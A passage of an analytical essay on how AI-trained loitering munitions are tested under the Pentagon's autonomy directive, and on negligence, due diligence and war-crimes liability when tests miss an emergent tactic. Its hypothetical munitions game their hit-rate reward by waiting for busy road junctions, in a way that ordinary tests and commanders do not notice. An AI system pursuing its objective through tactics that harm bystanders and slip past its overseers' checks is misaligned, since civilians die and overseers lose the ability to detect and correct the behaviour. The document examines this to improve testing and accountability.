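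The requirement for realism is the most likely of these to have exposed the munitions' tendency to wait for road junctions. Real roads carry traffic, so an engineer who took the requirement seriously would have put buses in the simulator. But the directive doesn't list what a realistic test must contain. A test team could test only against jamming, decoys and cyber-attacks, which the directive names, and leave traffic out of the simulator.

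The time limit could also help. Suppose the commander allows five minutes between identifying a launcher and diving on it. A munition that followed a launcher for longer would have to prompt an operator, and the operators would soon wonder why the prompts were so frequent. If the limit were thirty minutes and most launchers reached a junction within ten, the operators would notice nothing unusual.

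The directive sets no figure for acceptable risk. Its glossary defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", since a weapon that never fired would avoid such engagements but couldn't do its job. An under secretary oversees work on minimum thresholds. Under the 3/n rule, the number of failure-free missions required depends on the threshold, so engineers can't know whether they have tested enough until someone sets it.

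### Five words on emergent behaviour

The directive requires testing to include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". It does not define such behaviour, name a method for finding it or specify how much analysis is enough. A team could claim to have done the analysis after comparing the trained policy with doctrine, searching for dives near people and asking pilots and lawyers to watch recordings. It could make the same claim after only writing a paragraph reporting that it saw nothing odd in 300 missions.

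Whether the munitions pass depends on how strictly engineers interpret "function as anticipated". They pass on a loose reading, because everyone anticipated that they would destroy launchers, and they do. Under a strict reading, they fail the first time they hold fire with a launcher in full view, because nobody anticipated that. The strict reading fits better with a rule that also mentions unanticipated behaviour. It would require engineers to write down, before testing the weapon, how they expect it to behave. A departure from those expectations need not rule the weapon out, but someone would have to decide whether it does.

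The directive leaves testing methods to other offices. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer issues guidance on testing AI in these weapons, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees standards for realistic trials. In December 2024, the department issued a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

### What senior officials check

Three senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and again before fielding. They work from a different checklist each time.

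Before development, officials verify that the weapon's design and intended use, including its "target selection and engagement logic", account for risks to non-targets. This is a good check for the munitions, but it comes too early. A trained weapon acquires its engagement logic during development, so the junction tactic may not exist yet when officials do the check.

The checklist before fielding does not repeat that question or mention emergent behaviour. It covers performance in realistic conditions, operator training, clear controls and a completed legal review. Tests must also have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct "any unintended system behaviors" found in later operations. That is a sensible precaution, but it depends on somebody in the field noticing the behaviour, and soldiers have little reason to look for it if their munitions keep hitting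 launchers.

The rules on which weapons need this review have a larger gap. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, are exempt. Under the directive's definition, such a weapon may still control the "timing of when to fire". If an operator selected a launcher on a screen and sent four munitions after it, the munitions would wait for a junction as before, but no senior official would have to approve them. The testing rules would still apply, because they also cover semi-autonomous weapons.

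The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not cover testing, so engineers must still analyse the weapon's emergent behaviour. A separate paragraph still requires legal review. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* records that a section on notification of these waivers is now law.

### Retesting after a change

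After a weapon's initial operational trials, engineers must test later changes to make sure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". They must also identify any new operating states, and the test office can order further trials of those.

These rules might not catch the change described earlier, in which a small correction to one hit rate made the munitions start waiting for junctions when three were left instead of two. No safety feature got worse. The directive defines an operating state only as a variable or vector that reflects the system's status, so engineers can choose whether to include the number of munitions left. If they recognise only searching, following and diving, the new version has the same states as the old one. If they also count the munitions left, "following without attacking, three left" is a new state, and the test office can ask for trials of it.

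A new senior review has a higher threshold. It is required only if the weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers the weapon. Correcting one number probably wouldn't meet that threshold, however much it changed the tactic.

The directive better covers weapons that stay the same while their surroundings change. It requires the armed service that owns the weapon to monitor whether a new environment calls for more testing. Moving the munitions from a desert to a city should therefore lead to new tests even if the software is unchanged.

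### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. It gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and required a review every year after that. According to CSIS, the directive had never had a fixed revision schedule. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for a modest revision of the directive's definitions. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. Until a new version is public, the 2023 text is the best guide to what the Pentagon expects of testers.

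The White House memorandum orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also requires rigorous testing. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, argues that the memorandum makes speed and safeguards joint requirements, and adds that a standard is only as good as the means of verifying it.

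The memorandum requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The munitions already meet most of this standard. They are reliable by the memorandum's definition because they perform as required without failing. They could also be robust, which means maintaining their performance in varied circumstances. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour to pursue given objectives, which the engineers did with the reward. Controllability is more useful because it means being able to monitor a system's "operation and outcomes" and correct them. This monitoring would expose the tactic if the outcomes included the people near each strike.

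The memorandum's orders on test methods may have more effect. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security, for publication "where appropriate". Officials must also plan an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. A shared range could offer realistic traffic and opponents that learn, which a small weapons programme might never build.

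Some in Congress fear that the update will weaken testing. In June, Senator Ruben Gallego's office announced that he had warned the Pentagon against a revision that shortens testing or reduces existing safeguards. Michael Horowitz, the former official who worked on the 2023 version, is less worried. He told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that he trusts the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. He is probably right about weapons that crash or miss, because commanders will complain about them. But the munitions at the junction hit more often than munitions that attack on sight, so a commander who wanted reliable weapons would prefer the ones at the junction.

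### What Congress might require

The existing review process is set by a directive, which is easier to change than a law. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved provisions that would write that process into law and set criteria for testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The provisions are part of the annual defence policy bill and largely follow the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), which two Democratic senators proposed.

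Two of the provisions could help detect emergent tactics. One would require weapons to keep records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets. They would show why the munitions picked a launcher, though perhaps not why they waited before attacking it. The other would create a central repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. An analyst could use it to compare strikes from many units, but only if the units reported them, and they might not report a clean hit on a valid target because it doesn't look like an incident.

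The bill had not become law by the autumn. The House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212 in July, but a Senate vote to take up the committee's bill failed despite a majority of 50 to 46, as the watchdog group POGO (2026) reported in September. Negotiators from the two chambers were then due to agree on a common text. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still referred to the act by its Senate bill number, which suggests that the negotiators had not finished.

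An earlier law, the defence act for fiscal year 2026, may also lead to better tests. It requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Whether that helps here will depend on whether the framework covers small trained policies like those in the munitions, as well as large general models.

### Is the testing done?

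Outsiders can't tell whether the required testing is done. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about the review process, a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss any particular weapon. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review as of 2019, seven years after the Pentagon introduced it. Perhaps no weapon had needed one, or perhaps the reviews were secret.

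In 2026 a defence official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment" and expressly covers weapons that engage targets without further input. If an operator had to approve every target, there would have been very little for the senior review to cover. The official's statement therefore doesn't show which weapons the department has tested or how.

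The office best placed to check, that of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, has shrunk. Congress created it in 1983 so that someone independent of the buyers would judge whether weapons work. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would reduce its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The Senate committee's bill would still make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons function as anticipated.

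The armed services run most tests themselves, so testing may continue despite the cuts, but an outsider is now less likely to go through the raw records and ask where the strikes fell. Even before the cuts, the office approved test plans only for the largest programmes and for others placed under its oversight, so it might never have reviewed the plan for a cheap loitering munition.

Senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon, more specifically, whether its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group has staff dedicated to analysing civilian harm during the development, testing and fielding of weapons. Such staff would be the most likely to ask who else was at the junction. Gallego told NOTUS about a week later that Hegseth's office had not replied.

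### Other countries and the UN talks

British and Australian rules rely more on general duties and repeated review. Britain's JSP 936, a 2024 directive on dependable military AI, implements ethical principles that require AI systems to be demonstrably reliable and perform as expected. A team could meet that standard by showing that the munitions hit launchers. Repeated reviews give lawyers more chances to notice a tactic, but each review is limited by the quality of the test evidence that comes with it.

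Few other states are known to review weapons, so comparable testing rules are probably rare. International rules are weaker still. In 2019, states in the UN talks on autonomous weapons endorsed guiding principles that call for risk assessment and mitigation during design, development, testing and deployment. Neither these principles nor the group's 2025 draft text, which also covers testing, is binding. States have no mandate to negotiate a treaty after the November 2026 review conference, so they are unlikely to accept a treaty duty to test these weapons soon.

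Of these rules, only the American one, with its phrase about emergent behaviour, comes close to requiring a search for unexpected tactics. The others mostly require evidence that a weapon works as intended. Even under the American rule, a team can comply by examining only the behaviour that appears in its ordinary tests.

A stronger but still short rule could require engineers to record how they expect the weapon to behave, report every regular departure from those expectations, and search for the harms on a list drawn up by lawyers. It could also require them to let an independent team check their work by planting tactics for them to find.

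### The case for fielding faster

The strongest argument against demanding more tests is that people die during the delay. While the munitions are being tested, enemy launchers keep firing on soldiers and civilians, and the force may have to use older, less accurate weapons. A reviewer who considers only the harm a new weapon might do will miss these deaths.

Test results can also become outdated. If enemy launcher crews change their methods every month and a full test takes three months, the final report describes how the weapon performs against methods the crews no longer use. Engineers may learn more from a few weeks of combat than from a year of simulation. Rules can become outdated too. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told NOTUS that a new AI policy may be outdated within six months, and that the United States has to respond to whatever its adversaries introduce.

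The American government largely accepts this argument. In September 2026 Hegseth announced a new four-star command for autonomous warfare, meant to address an acquisition system that isn't keeping up with technology (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). An internal memo gives the command until 1 October 2027 to reach initial capability (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A spokesperson said the Pentagon's counter-drone task force "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* also lists the "lagging pace" of buying innovative technologies among the country's military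 weaknesses.

Suppose a force could fly 20 missions a week with the munitions, and full testing would take six weeks, or 120 missions. Suppose also that each launcher that survives a mission, or that the force can't attack for lack of munitions, kills one person before the force destroys it some other way. As before, the open road is empty. The table compares fielding the trained munitions at once with fielding them after six weeks of testing. In the last column, the force tests for one day, finds that the munitions wait to attack by comparing their behavior with doctrine, and fields them with a simple rule to attack on sight.

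| Bystanders killed per mission with a junction strike | Deaths if fielded at once | Deaths if the force waits six weeks | Deaths after one day of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 120 | 18 |
| 3 | 113 | 120 | 18 |
| 5 | 182 | 120 | 18 |

A day of testing beats both fielding at once and a six-week delay in every row of the table. Fielding at once would do better than a day of testing only if junction strikes killed fewer than about one bystander in every four such missions. It does beat a six-week delay unless a junction strike kills more than about three bystanders on average, which is a real point in favour of speed, but nobody can know which row applies without simulating the traffic.

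Whether each strike is lawful depends on the harm expected from it, not on these totals. A day may also be too short to find a rarer tactic. Still, most of the delay comes from live trials, approvals and arguments over data, not simulation. A ministry in a hurry could shorten the approvals and still run the simulations.

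## Is it negligent to field a weapon without such testing?

Suppose a ministry fields the loitering munitions without even simulating them in traffic, and two weeks later a strike at a junction kills four people on a bus. Most people would call the ministry careless, but the legal answer depends on the standard. Under international law, the state had to take reasonable steps to prevent unlawful attacks. Under the civil law of negligence, whoever failed to take reasonable care may owe the families money. Under criminal law, an individual can go to prison, but usually only for something worse than carelessness.

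The ministry in this example probably falls short of the first two standards, although American law would bar most such families from suing. A war crimes conviction is very unlikely.

### Due diligence by the state

Due diligence is a duty to take the steps a reasonable state would take to prevent a harm, and it is judged by the state's conduct rather than the outcome. *Handle with Care* (Coco and Dias, 2023) applies it to the risks of AI. One of the first major due diligence cases arose from the American Civil War, when a British shipyard built the warship *Alabama* for the Confederacy and Britain failed to stop it leaving port. In 1872 an arbitration tribunal in Geneva ordered Britain to pay $15.5 million for the damage done by the *Alabama* and other raiders. The tribunal held that diligence must be in proportion to the risk, and it rejected Britain's defence that its own laws had given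 it too little power to act. A state that says it has no procedure for testing autonomous weapons is making a similar defence.

The duty to assess weapons can rest on Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, in which states promise to respect the conventions and ensure respect for them. Goussac and Liivoja argue that a state that fields a military AI system without assessing whether forces can use it lawfully has failed to take a reasonable step to prevent violations. They add that this duty, unlike the one in Article 36, is not limited to new weapons or to the period before use, so it also suits software that changes in service.

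The ministry could reply that it did make an assessment, since a lawyer read the test report. Goussac and Liivoja show that some assessment is necessary, but not how thorough it must be. The tribunal's idea of proportion helps answer that. The munitions kill people without further human input, so the risk is high. The developer has already run millions of simulated missions to train them, so running a few thousand more with buses on the roads would take little extra effort. A small country that buys the finished munitions has no simulator, but it could ask the seller for those results or keep the munitions away from towns until it has them.

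States and scholars disagree about how far Common Article 1 reaches. The Lieber Institute's *Common Article 1 of the 1949 Geneva Conventions* (2024) argues that it covers only a state's own forces and others under its control. The ICRC believes states must also try to prevent violations by other states. Hill-Cawthorne's *Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions* (2023) defends the wider reading and finds that most state practice supports it, though some does not.

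This dispute matters for exports but not for a ministry that arms its own troops, because both sides accept a duty towards those troops. When Nicaragua sued Germany in 2024 over arms supplied to Israel, Germany argued that even the broadest plausible reading of Common Article 1 requires only a proper risk assessment before export. An exporter that never asked what the munitions do near civilians would fail even that test. The Lieber Institute post considers Germany's concession a mistake, and on its reading Common Article 1 would not require the exporter to ask.

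A more serious difficulty is that nobody has spelled out what a state's duty towards its own forces includes. Denmark's military manual gives two examples, enforcing the conventions through national law and informing commanders of their obligations, but neither is a weapons test. Still, it would be odd to require a state to teach its commanders the rule of proportionality but allow it to give them a weapon whose danger to civilians nobody has checked.

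A state that has joined Additional Protocol I also breaches Article 36 as soon as it adopts a weapon without reviewing it, even if nobody is ever hurt. Whether a state is responsible for an unlawful strike when it took every reasonable step is a separate question.

### Precautions in attack

More specifically, Article 57 of the protocol requires armed forces to take constant care to spare civilians in military operations. People who plan or decide on an attack must take all feasible precautions, including in their choice of weapons, to avoid or at least minimize harm to civilians. Precautions are feasible if they are practically possible in the circumstances, considering both humanitarian and military needs.

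These duties fall mainly on the people who plan and carry out attacks, so they fit testing awkwardly. Engineers finish most of their tests long before an attack, and a commander at the front cannot redo them. According to the ICRC, commanders must do everything feasible to obtain the information they need to assess the likely consequences, but they decide on the information reasonably available to them. A commander who received a clean test report and had no reason to doubt it may well have done enough. In that case, the carelessness occurred at the ministry months earlier, and due diligence covers it better than Article 57 does.

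Article 57 becomes more useful once commanders have a choice. Suppose the force can load either the trained policy or the simple rule of attacking on sight. The simple rule destroys 87% of launchers, compared with 93% for the trained policy, and harms no bystanders if the open road is empty. The ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon cannot excuse a force from a precaution that would have been feasible with another weapon. A commander who knew about the junctions would have trouble justifying the trained policy near a town for a gain of six percentage points, but commanders can make this choice only if someone has found the tactic.

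### Firing blind

The ICRC's comparison with blind firing does not depend on finding a better alternative, and it applies to individual attacks as well as weapon designs. The ICRC argues that an attack breaks the rule against indiscriminate attacks when the users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain the weapon's effects in the circumstances of that attack, even if forces can use the weapon lawfully elsewhere.

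On this view, whether someone has broken the rule does not depend on the outcome. A soldier who fires over a wall without looking has broken it even if every bullet happens to hit an enemy. Since tests are the main way to learn what a trained weapon will do, this view comes close to making testing a legal condition of use.

The negligence argument is strongest for a weapon that nobody has tested. The ICRC's example is a commander who activates a weapon without knowing whether anything other than enemy military vehicles could trigger a strike. The munitions are a harder case because their tests correctly showed that only launchers trigger a dive. The commander still does not know where the dives will happen or who will be nearby, but lawyers would normally treat that as a matter of proportionality. The ICRC asks for "a reasonable degree of certainty" about effects, which a clean test report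 seems to provide. The argument is therefore stronger against a ministry that ran no tests than against one that ran the wrong tests.

### Civil negligence and the Hand formula

A negligence claim requires a duty of care owed to the victim, a breach of that duty through failure to take reasonable care, a harm for which the law allows compensation, and proof that the breach caused the harm. The deaths on the bus are clearly such a harm, and a manufacturer ordinarily owes a duty to people whom its product foreseeably endangers. To prove causation, the families would have to show that testing would have revealed the tactic. The rest of this section concerns breach.

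American lawyers often approach breach through a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while the man who should have been aboard was ashore. Hand reasoned that leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss.

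Suppose the engineers have retrained the munitions to avoid busy junctions, and the question is whether to test them further. Extra testing, mostly in live trials, would cost $30 million and have a 50% chance of catching any remaining junction tactic. The force plans 2,000 missions, and each strike at a busy junction causes a $20 million loss. If such strikes occur in 0.3% of missions, the expected loss is $120 million from six strikes. Testing would prevent half of that, or $60 million, which is twice its cost, so the formula requires it. If the rate is 0.1%, the expected loss is $40 million from two strikes. Testing would then prevent $20 million, which is less than its cost, so the formula does not require it.

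Whether it is negligent to field the weapon without further testing depends on whether emergent strategies occur in more or less than 0.15% of missions. After 1,000 simulated missions without one, any rate up to 0.3% is still plausible, so the engineers cannot tell whether the rate is above or below that threshold without more testing.

A court judges care by what a reasonable person would have believed at the time, so it does not need to know the true rate. Suppose the engineers reasonably think there is a one in four chance that the rate is 0.3%, and that otherwise it is zero. They would expect testing to prevent $15 million of loss, and could decline it without being negligent. If they reasonably put the chance at three in four, the expected loss prevented would be $45 million, and declining to test would be negligent. A developer therefore has a financial reason to be optimistic about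 its own weapon, because a low estimate can spare it the cost of testing.

The best solution is to run a cheaper test first. Suppose another 2,000 simulated missions with realistic traffic would cost $200,000, mostly for engineers' time. The chance that they reveal the tactic depends on how common it is.

| Missions with a strike at a busy junction | Expected loss over 2,000 missions | Loss prevented by live trials costing $30 million | Loss prevented by simulation costing $200,000 |
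|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | $120 million | $60 million | $120 million |
| 0.1% | $40 million | $20 million | $35 million |
| 0.01% | $4 million | $2 million | $700,000 |
| 0.001% | $400,000 | $200,000 | $8,000 |

The simulation is worth its cost in the first three rows, but the live trials are worth theirs only in the first. The last column optimistically assumes that the simulator is accurate and that testers recognize every bad strike. Live trials have to justify their cost by finding errors in the simulator.

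The original munitions strike at a junction in 29% of missions. Even if only one in ten of those junctions were busy, 2,000 missions would cause 58 harmful strikes and a loss of more than $1 billion. That loss far exceeds the $200,000 saved by skipping the testing, so no reasonable developer would skip it.

The formula's result depends on whose estimate of the loss is used, a weakness that matters more in war than in New York harbour. American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan often paid families a few thousand dollars for a death. At $5,000 each, the deaths of the four people on the bus would count as a $20,000 loss, and at a rate of 0.3% the live trials would prevent only $60,000 of loss. A ministry that counted only its own payments would hardly ever have to test anything. The formula should count what the victims lose, even if the state pays much less.

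The burden also includes any deaths that a delay causes, which may justify skipping slow live trials but not a few hours of simulation.

### Does common practice excuse it?

A developer that doesn't search for unexpected tactics may be negligent even if no other developer does so. Hand rejected a defence based on common practice in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank the barges off New Jersey. Weather broadcasts would have warned the crews in time to shelter, but neither tug had a working radio receiver. Although few tug owners supplied them, Hand held the owners liable because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device. He wrote that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

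The radios were cheap, reliable and already on sale, and storms were a familiar danger. The same is true of simulated traffic and the danger it tests for. Anyone who trains weapons by reinforcement learning should know that optimizers find unexpected tactics, and the American directive has required testers to look for them. The comparison is weaker for other methods, such as inspecting a neural network for signs of a hidden tactic. Such inspection is still largely research, so a court would be unlikely to call a developer careless for omitting it.

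Common practice still counts as evidence of what is reasonable, and courts give it great weight in some professions, notably medicine. A defence firm would argue for similar treatment because judges know little about weapons. That argument is weaker when the firm skipped a step as simple as putting buses on a road.

### Getting into an American court

Carelessness does not always make someone liable, particularly a government. The United States can be sued for negligence only because Congress allowed it in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which has several exceptions.

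One exception covers the combatant activities of the armed forces in wartime, and another covers claims that arise in a foreign country. Together they would bar almost any suit against the government over a strike abroad, however bad the testing was. After the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, families sued both the United States and the makers of the ship's air defence system. A federal appeals court dismissed the claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992), relying on the combatant-activities exception.

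The discretionary-function exception protects official decisions that involve judgement about public policy, such as how to balance safety against cost. But in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a baby had caught polio from an oral vaccine, and the family alleged that officials had licensed the vaccine without receiving test data that the rules required. The Supreme Court let the claim go ahead because officials have no discretion to skip a mandatory step.

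That distinction would matter if a munition killed a civilian driver near a training range in Nevada, where the other two exceptions would probably not apply. The Pentagon's directive requires an analysis of emergent behaviour. If the testers did none, the driver's family could argue that the testers had skipped a mandatory step. If they did a poor one, the government would answer that the directive leaves the method to the testers' judgement, and it would probably win even if they had done almost no analysis.

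Families may have a better chance against the developer. In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), a Marine pilot had drowned in a crashed helicopter, and his father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward rather than outward, as the government's contract required. The Supreme Court held that a contractor has a defence against state negligence law if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers the contractor knew about. The decision drew on the discretionary-function exception (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

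The U.S. Supreme Court took a narrow view of such defences in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). A Taliban operative working for a military contractor had built a bomb at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan and killed five people. A wounded soldier sued the contractor for failing to supervise the man. A lower court dismissed the claim because it arose from combatant activities, but the Supreme Court revived it by six votes to three, holding that a contractor has no such protection for conduct the military neither ordered nor authorized.

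The majority repeated an example from *Boyle* that fits trained weapons well. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, the manufacturer can still be liable for leaving out a safety feature. A contract for the munitions might likewise specify a hit rate but not when they should dive. The developer chose how to reach that hit rate, or left that to an optimizer, and could have met both the contract and its duty of care.

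The developer could reply that when the Pentagon accepted the munitions, it approved a particular file of weights, and that a specification could hardly be more precise. A court should be wary of this argument because nobody at the Pentagon could have identified the tactic by inspecting the weights, so approving the file did not amount to choosing what the weapon does.

*Boyle*'s condition about warnings creates a worse problem because it covers only dangers that the supplier knew about. A developer could therefore meet that condition by never looking for the tactic, although the developer would still have to satisfy the other two parts of the test.

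Even a claim that survives these defences may fail because the evidence is secret. In 1987 Iraqi missiles hit the USS *Stark* and killed 37 sailors. Families sued the makers of Phalanx, the ship's automatic gun system, and in 1992 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case because a trial would have exposed state secrets. Logs of the munitions' simulated missions would probably be secret too. Justice Alito, dissenting in *Hencely*, warned that such suits could lead to demands for sensitive documents and to the questioning of commanders.

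British law takes a more sensible approach to which military decisions courts can review. In *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013), soldiers' families complained that the ministry had sent tanks to Iraq without equipment that could have prevented a friendly-fire attack. The UK Supreme Court allowed the claims to go to trial. The majority distinguished decisions made in the heat of battle, which courts leave alone, from decisions about equipment and training that officials make well beforehand. Deciding what to put in a simulator is clearly the second kind of decision.

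### Criminal liability

A war crime is a serious violation of the laws of war for which an individual can be punished. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), in *On Accountability for Violations of International Humanitarian Law Involving AWS*, treat war crimes separately from the wider set of wrongful acts for which a state is responsible. Most careless testing will belong to that wider set without being a war crime.

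The main obstacle is the mental element, which is what the accused must have intended or known. Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, normally requires both intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are "aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events". The crime of launching a disproportionate attack requires knowledge that the attack will cause clearly excessive harm. A commander who has never heard of the junction tactic lacks that knowledge, as does an engineer whose simulations never included a bus.

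The case is harder if an official learns that the munitions strike busy junctions in 0.3% of missions and fields them anyway. Such a strike is unlikely in any single mission, but the chance of at least one over 2,000 missions is more than 99%. A prosecutor could argue that the official knew the harm would occur in the ordinary course of events. The defence would answer that the crime concerns a particular attack, and that nobody knew which one would go wrong. The defence probably has the better reading of the statute, but the result is uncomfortable, because an official could knowingly accept about six harmful strikes if they were spread over enough missions.

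Other courts have accepted less than knowledge. In its 2003 *Galić* judgment, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness, or consciously taking an unjustified risk, was enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but negligence was not. Marta Bo has examined whether the Rome Statute's version of that crime can also cover people who knowingly take such risks with autonomous weapons. Even a recklessness standard would require the accused to have been aware of the danger, and knowing in general that trained software can surprise its makers is probably too vague to meet that requirement.

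Article 28 comes closest to a negligence standard. It makes military commanders liable for crimes by forces under their control if they knew or "should have known" about them and failed to take reasonable measures. A general who fielded the munitions untested is not liable under it, because the forces committed no crime. A munition cannot commit one, and the soldiers who launched it lacked the necessary knowledge. The standard is higher for civilian officials, who must have known about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

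Developers are even further from criminal liability. In a 2014 article on whether developers could be liable for war crimes, Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack pointed out that a war crime must be connected to an armed conflict, and engineers may finish a weapon years before the conflict in which forces use it. To convict a developer of assisting a crime, the International Criminal Court would also need proof that the developer acted for the purpose of facilitating it, so carelessness would not be enough.

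National law includes lesser charges. Under American military law, service members commit dereliction of duty if they neglect duties they knew of or reasonably should have known of. A test officer who signed off the analysis of emergent behaviour without doing it could face that charge. Armed forces seldom bring such charges. In 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Military investigators found violations of the law of armed conflict but no war crime, because the crew had not meant to hit a hospital. The Pentagon disciplined 16 people administratively and brought no criminal charges.

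Civilian engineers are mostly outside military law, but they can go to prison for lying about tests. In 2022 an American court sentenced a metallurgist to two and a half years for falsifying the results of strength tests on steel for Navy submarines. The case is typical of criminal law, which punishes people much more readily for inventing a test result than for failing to think of a test.

### What a reasonable programme's records would show

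If the families on the bus ever got a hearing, much would depend on what the programme wrote down before fielding. Besides a good test report, the file should explain what the team left out. An entry might say that the simulator contains cars and buses but no refugees on foot, that adding them would take three weeks, and that crews must therefore not use the munitions on evacuation routes. Such an entry would show a court that someone had made a decision about the omission, even if the court disagreed with it.

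For each major test that the team declined, the file should give the estimated cost, the harm the test might have prevented and the reason for the estimate. Each estimate must be dated, because after an accident anyone can produce a calculation in which the missing test was too expensive. If the team assumed a rate of 0.1%, the file should give the source. That figure would carry some weight if it came from simulated missions with traffic, but none if the simulated roads were empty.

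The records must also show that the findings reached the people who needed them. If testers learned that the munitions wait for junctions but the operating manual did not include a warning, the state would be in a worse position than if the testers had found nothing. Each software version needs its own entry, with the name of whoever accepted any unexpected behaviour.

Such records carry a risk for the people who keep them. A written finding proves that the company knew, which can turn an accident into a possible crime and oblige a supplier to warn the government. A cautious company lawyer might therefore advise engineers not to search too hard, or not to write down what they find. Negligence law gives companies a reason to search, because it also covers what they should have known, but that reason is weak if the families can never sue. A ministry can compensate by making the search and its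 records a condition of payment. The records would also help the developer, because without them it could hardly prove, after a strike like the one on the bus, that it had searched properly and found nothing.

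## Who is to blame if proper testing missed the strategy?

Suppose the records show that the developer searched properly. The engineers put traffic in the simulator, retrained the munitions, searched for dives near people and compared the new policy with doctrine. The new policy holds fire until a launcher stops somewhere that looks empty, and 300,000 simulated missions pass without a bad strike. Nobody realises that the policy detects traffic only by its warm engines, a cue that never fails in the simulator because every occupied vehicle there has its engine running. Then an air strike destroys a bridge, and a launcher has to queue for a river ferry among buses whose drivers have switched off their engines. The munitions hold fire until the launcher stops there, then dive, killing twelve passengers.

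Somebody decided to field this weapon, but it is hard to say what that person did wrong.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) named this problem in *The responsibility gap*. He starts from the idea that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being free to act differently. With an ordinary machine, the maker transfers control to the user through the manual. The user is responsible for the results of following it, and the maker is responsible if the machine doesn't behave as the manual describes. This fails for a learning machine because nobody can specify in advance what it will do. One of his examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting half an hour on the 34th floor, which the maker could not have predicted.

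Matthias is most concerned about machines that keep learning in use and make mistakes as part of learning. The munitions' policy is frozen, so engineers can test the version that will fly. That gives them more control than the lift's maker has, though how much more depends on what the tests can show.

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies the idea to war. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, and asks whom we should try for the crime. The programmers are at fault only if they were negligent. If they disclosed that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, responsibility passes to the officer who sends it into battle, just as a gunner is responsible for firing shells he knows sometimes land off target. But the more the weapon itself chooses its targets, Sparrow argues, the less fair it is to blame the officer for its choices.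 It also makes no sense to blame the machine, because we cannot punish something that is unable to suffer. He concludes that using such weapons is unethical, since a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

Sparrow was thinking of machines with something like beliefs and aims of their own. The munitions have only a reward that engineers wrote. Their commander is therefore more like the gunner, except that nobody has measured how the munitions behave at a ferry.

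### Tracing the deaths to a decision

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) divides the philosophers into fatalists, who think nobody can close the responsibility gap, and deflationists, who think existing institutions can cope with it. Compromises between the two include vicarious responsibility, in which one party answers for what another does.

The most common reply to the fatalists is that a person always decides to use the weapon. Wood (2024), in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a human is almost always responsible for the decision to deploy an autonomous weapon and for everything that follows. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) also attributes any responsibility gap to deliberate or negligent choices by institutions, not to the technology. Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, imagines a fully automatic car factory that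 starts only when somebody presses a button, and argues that the person who presses it is responsible for the cars.

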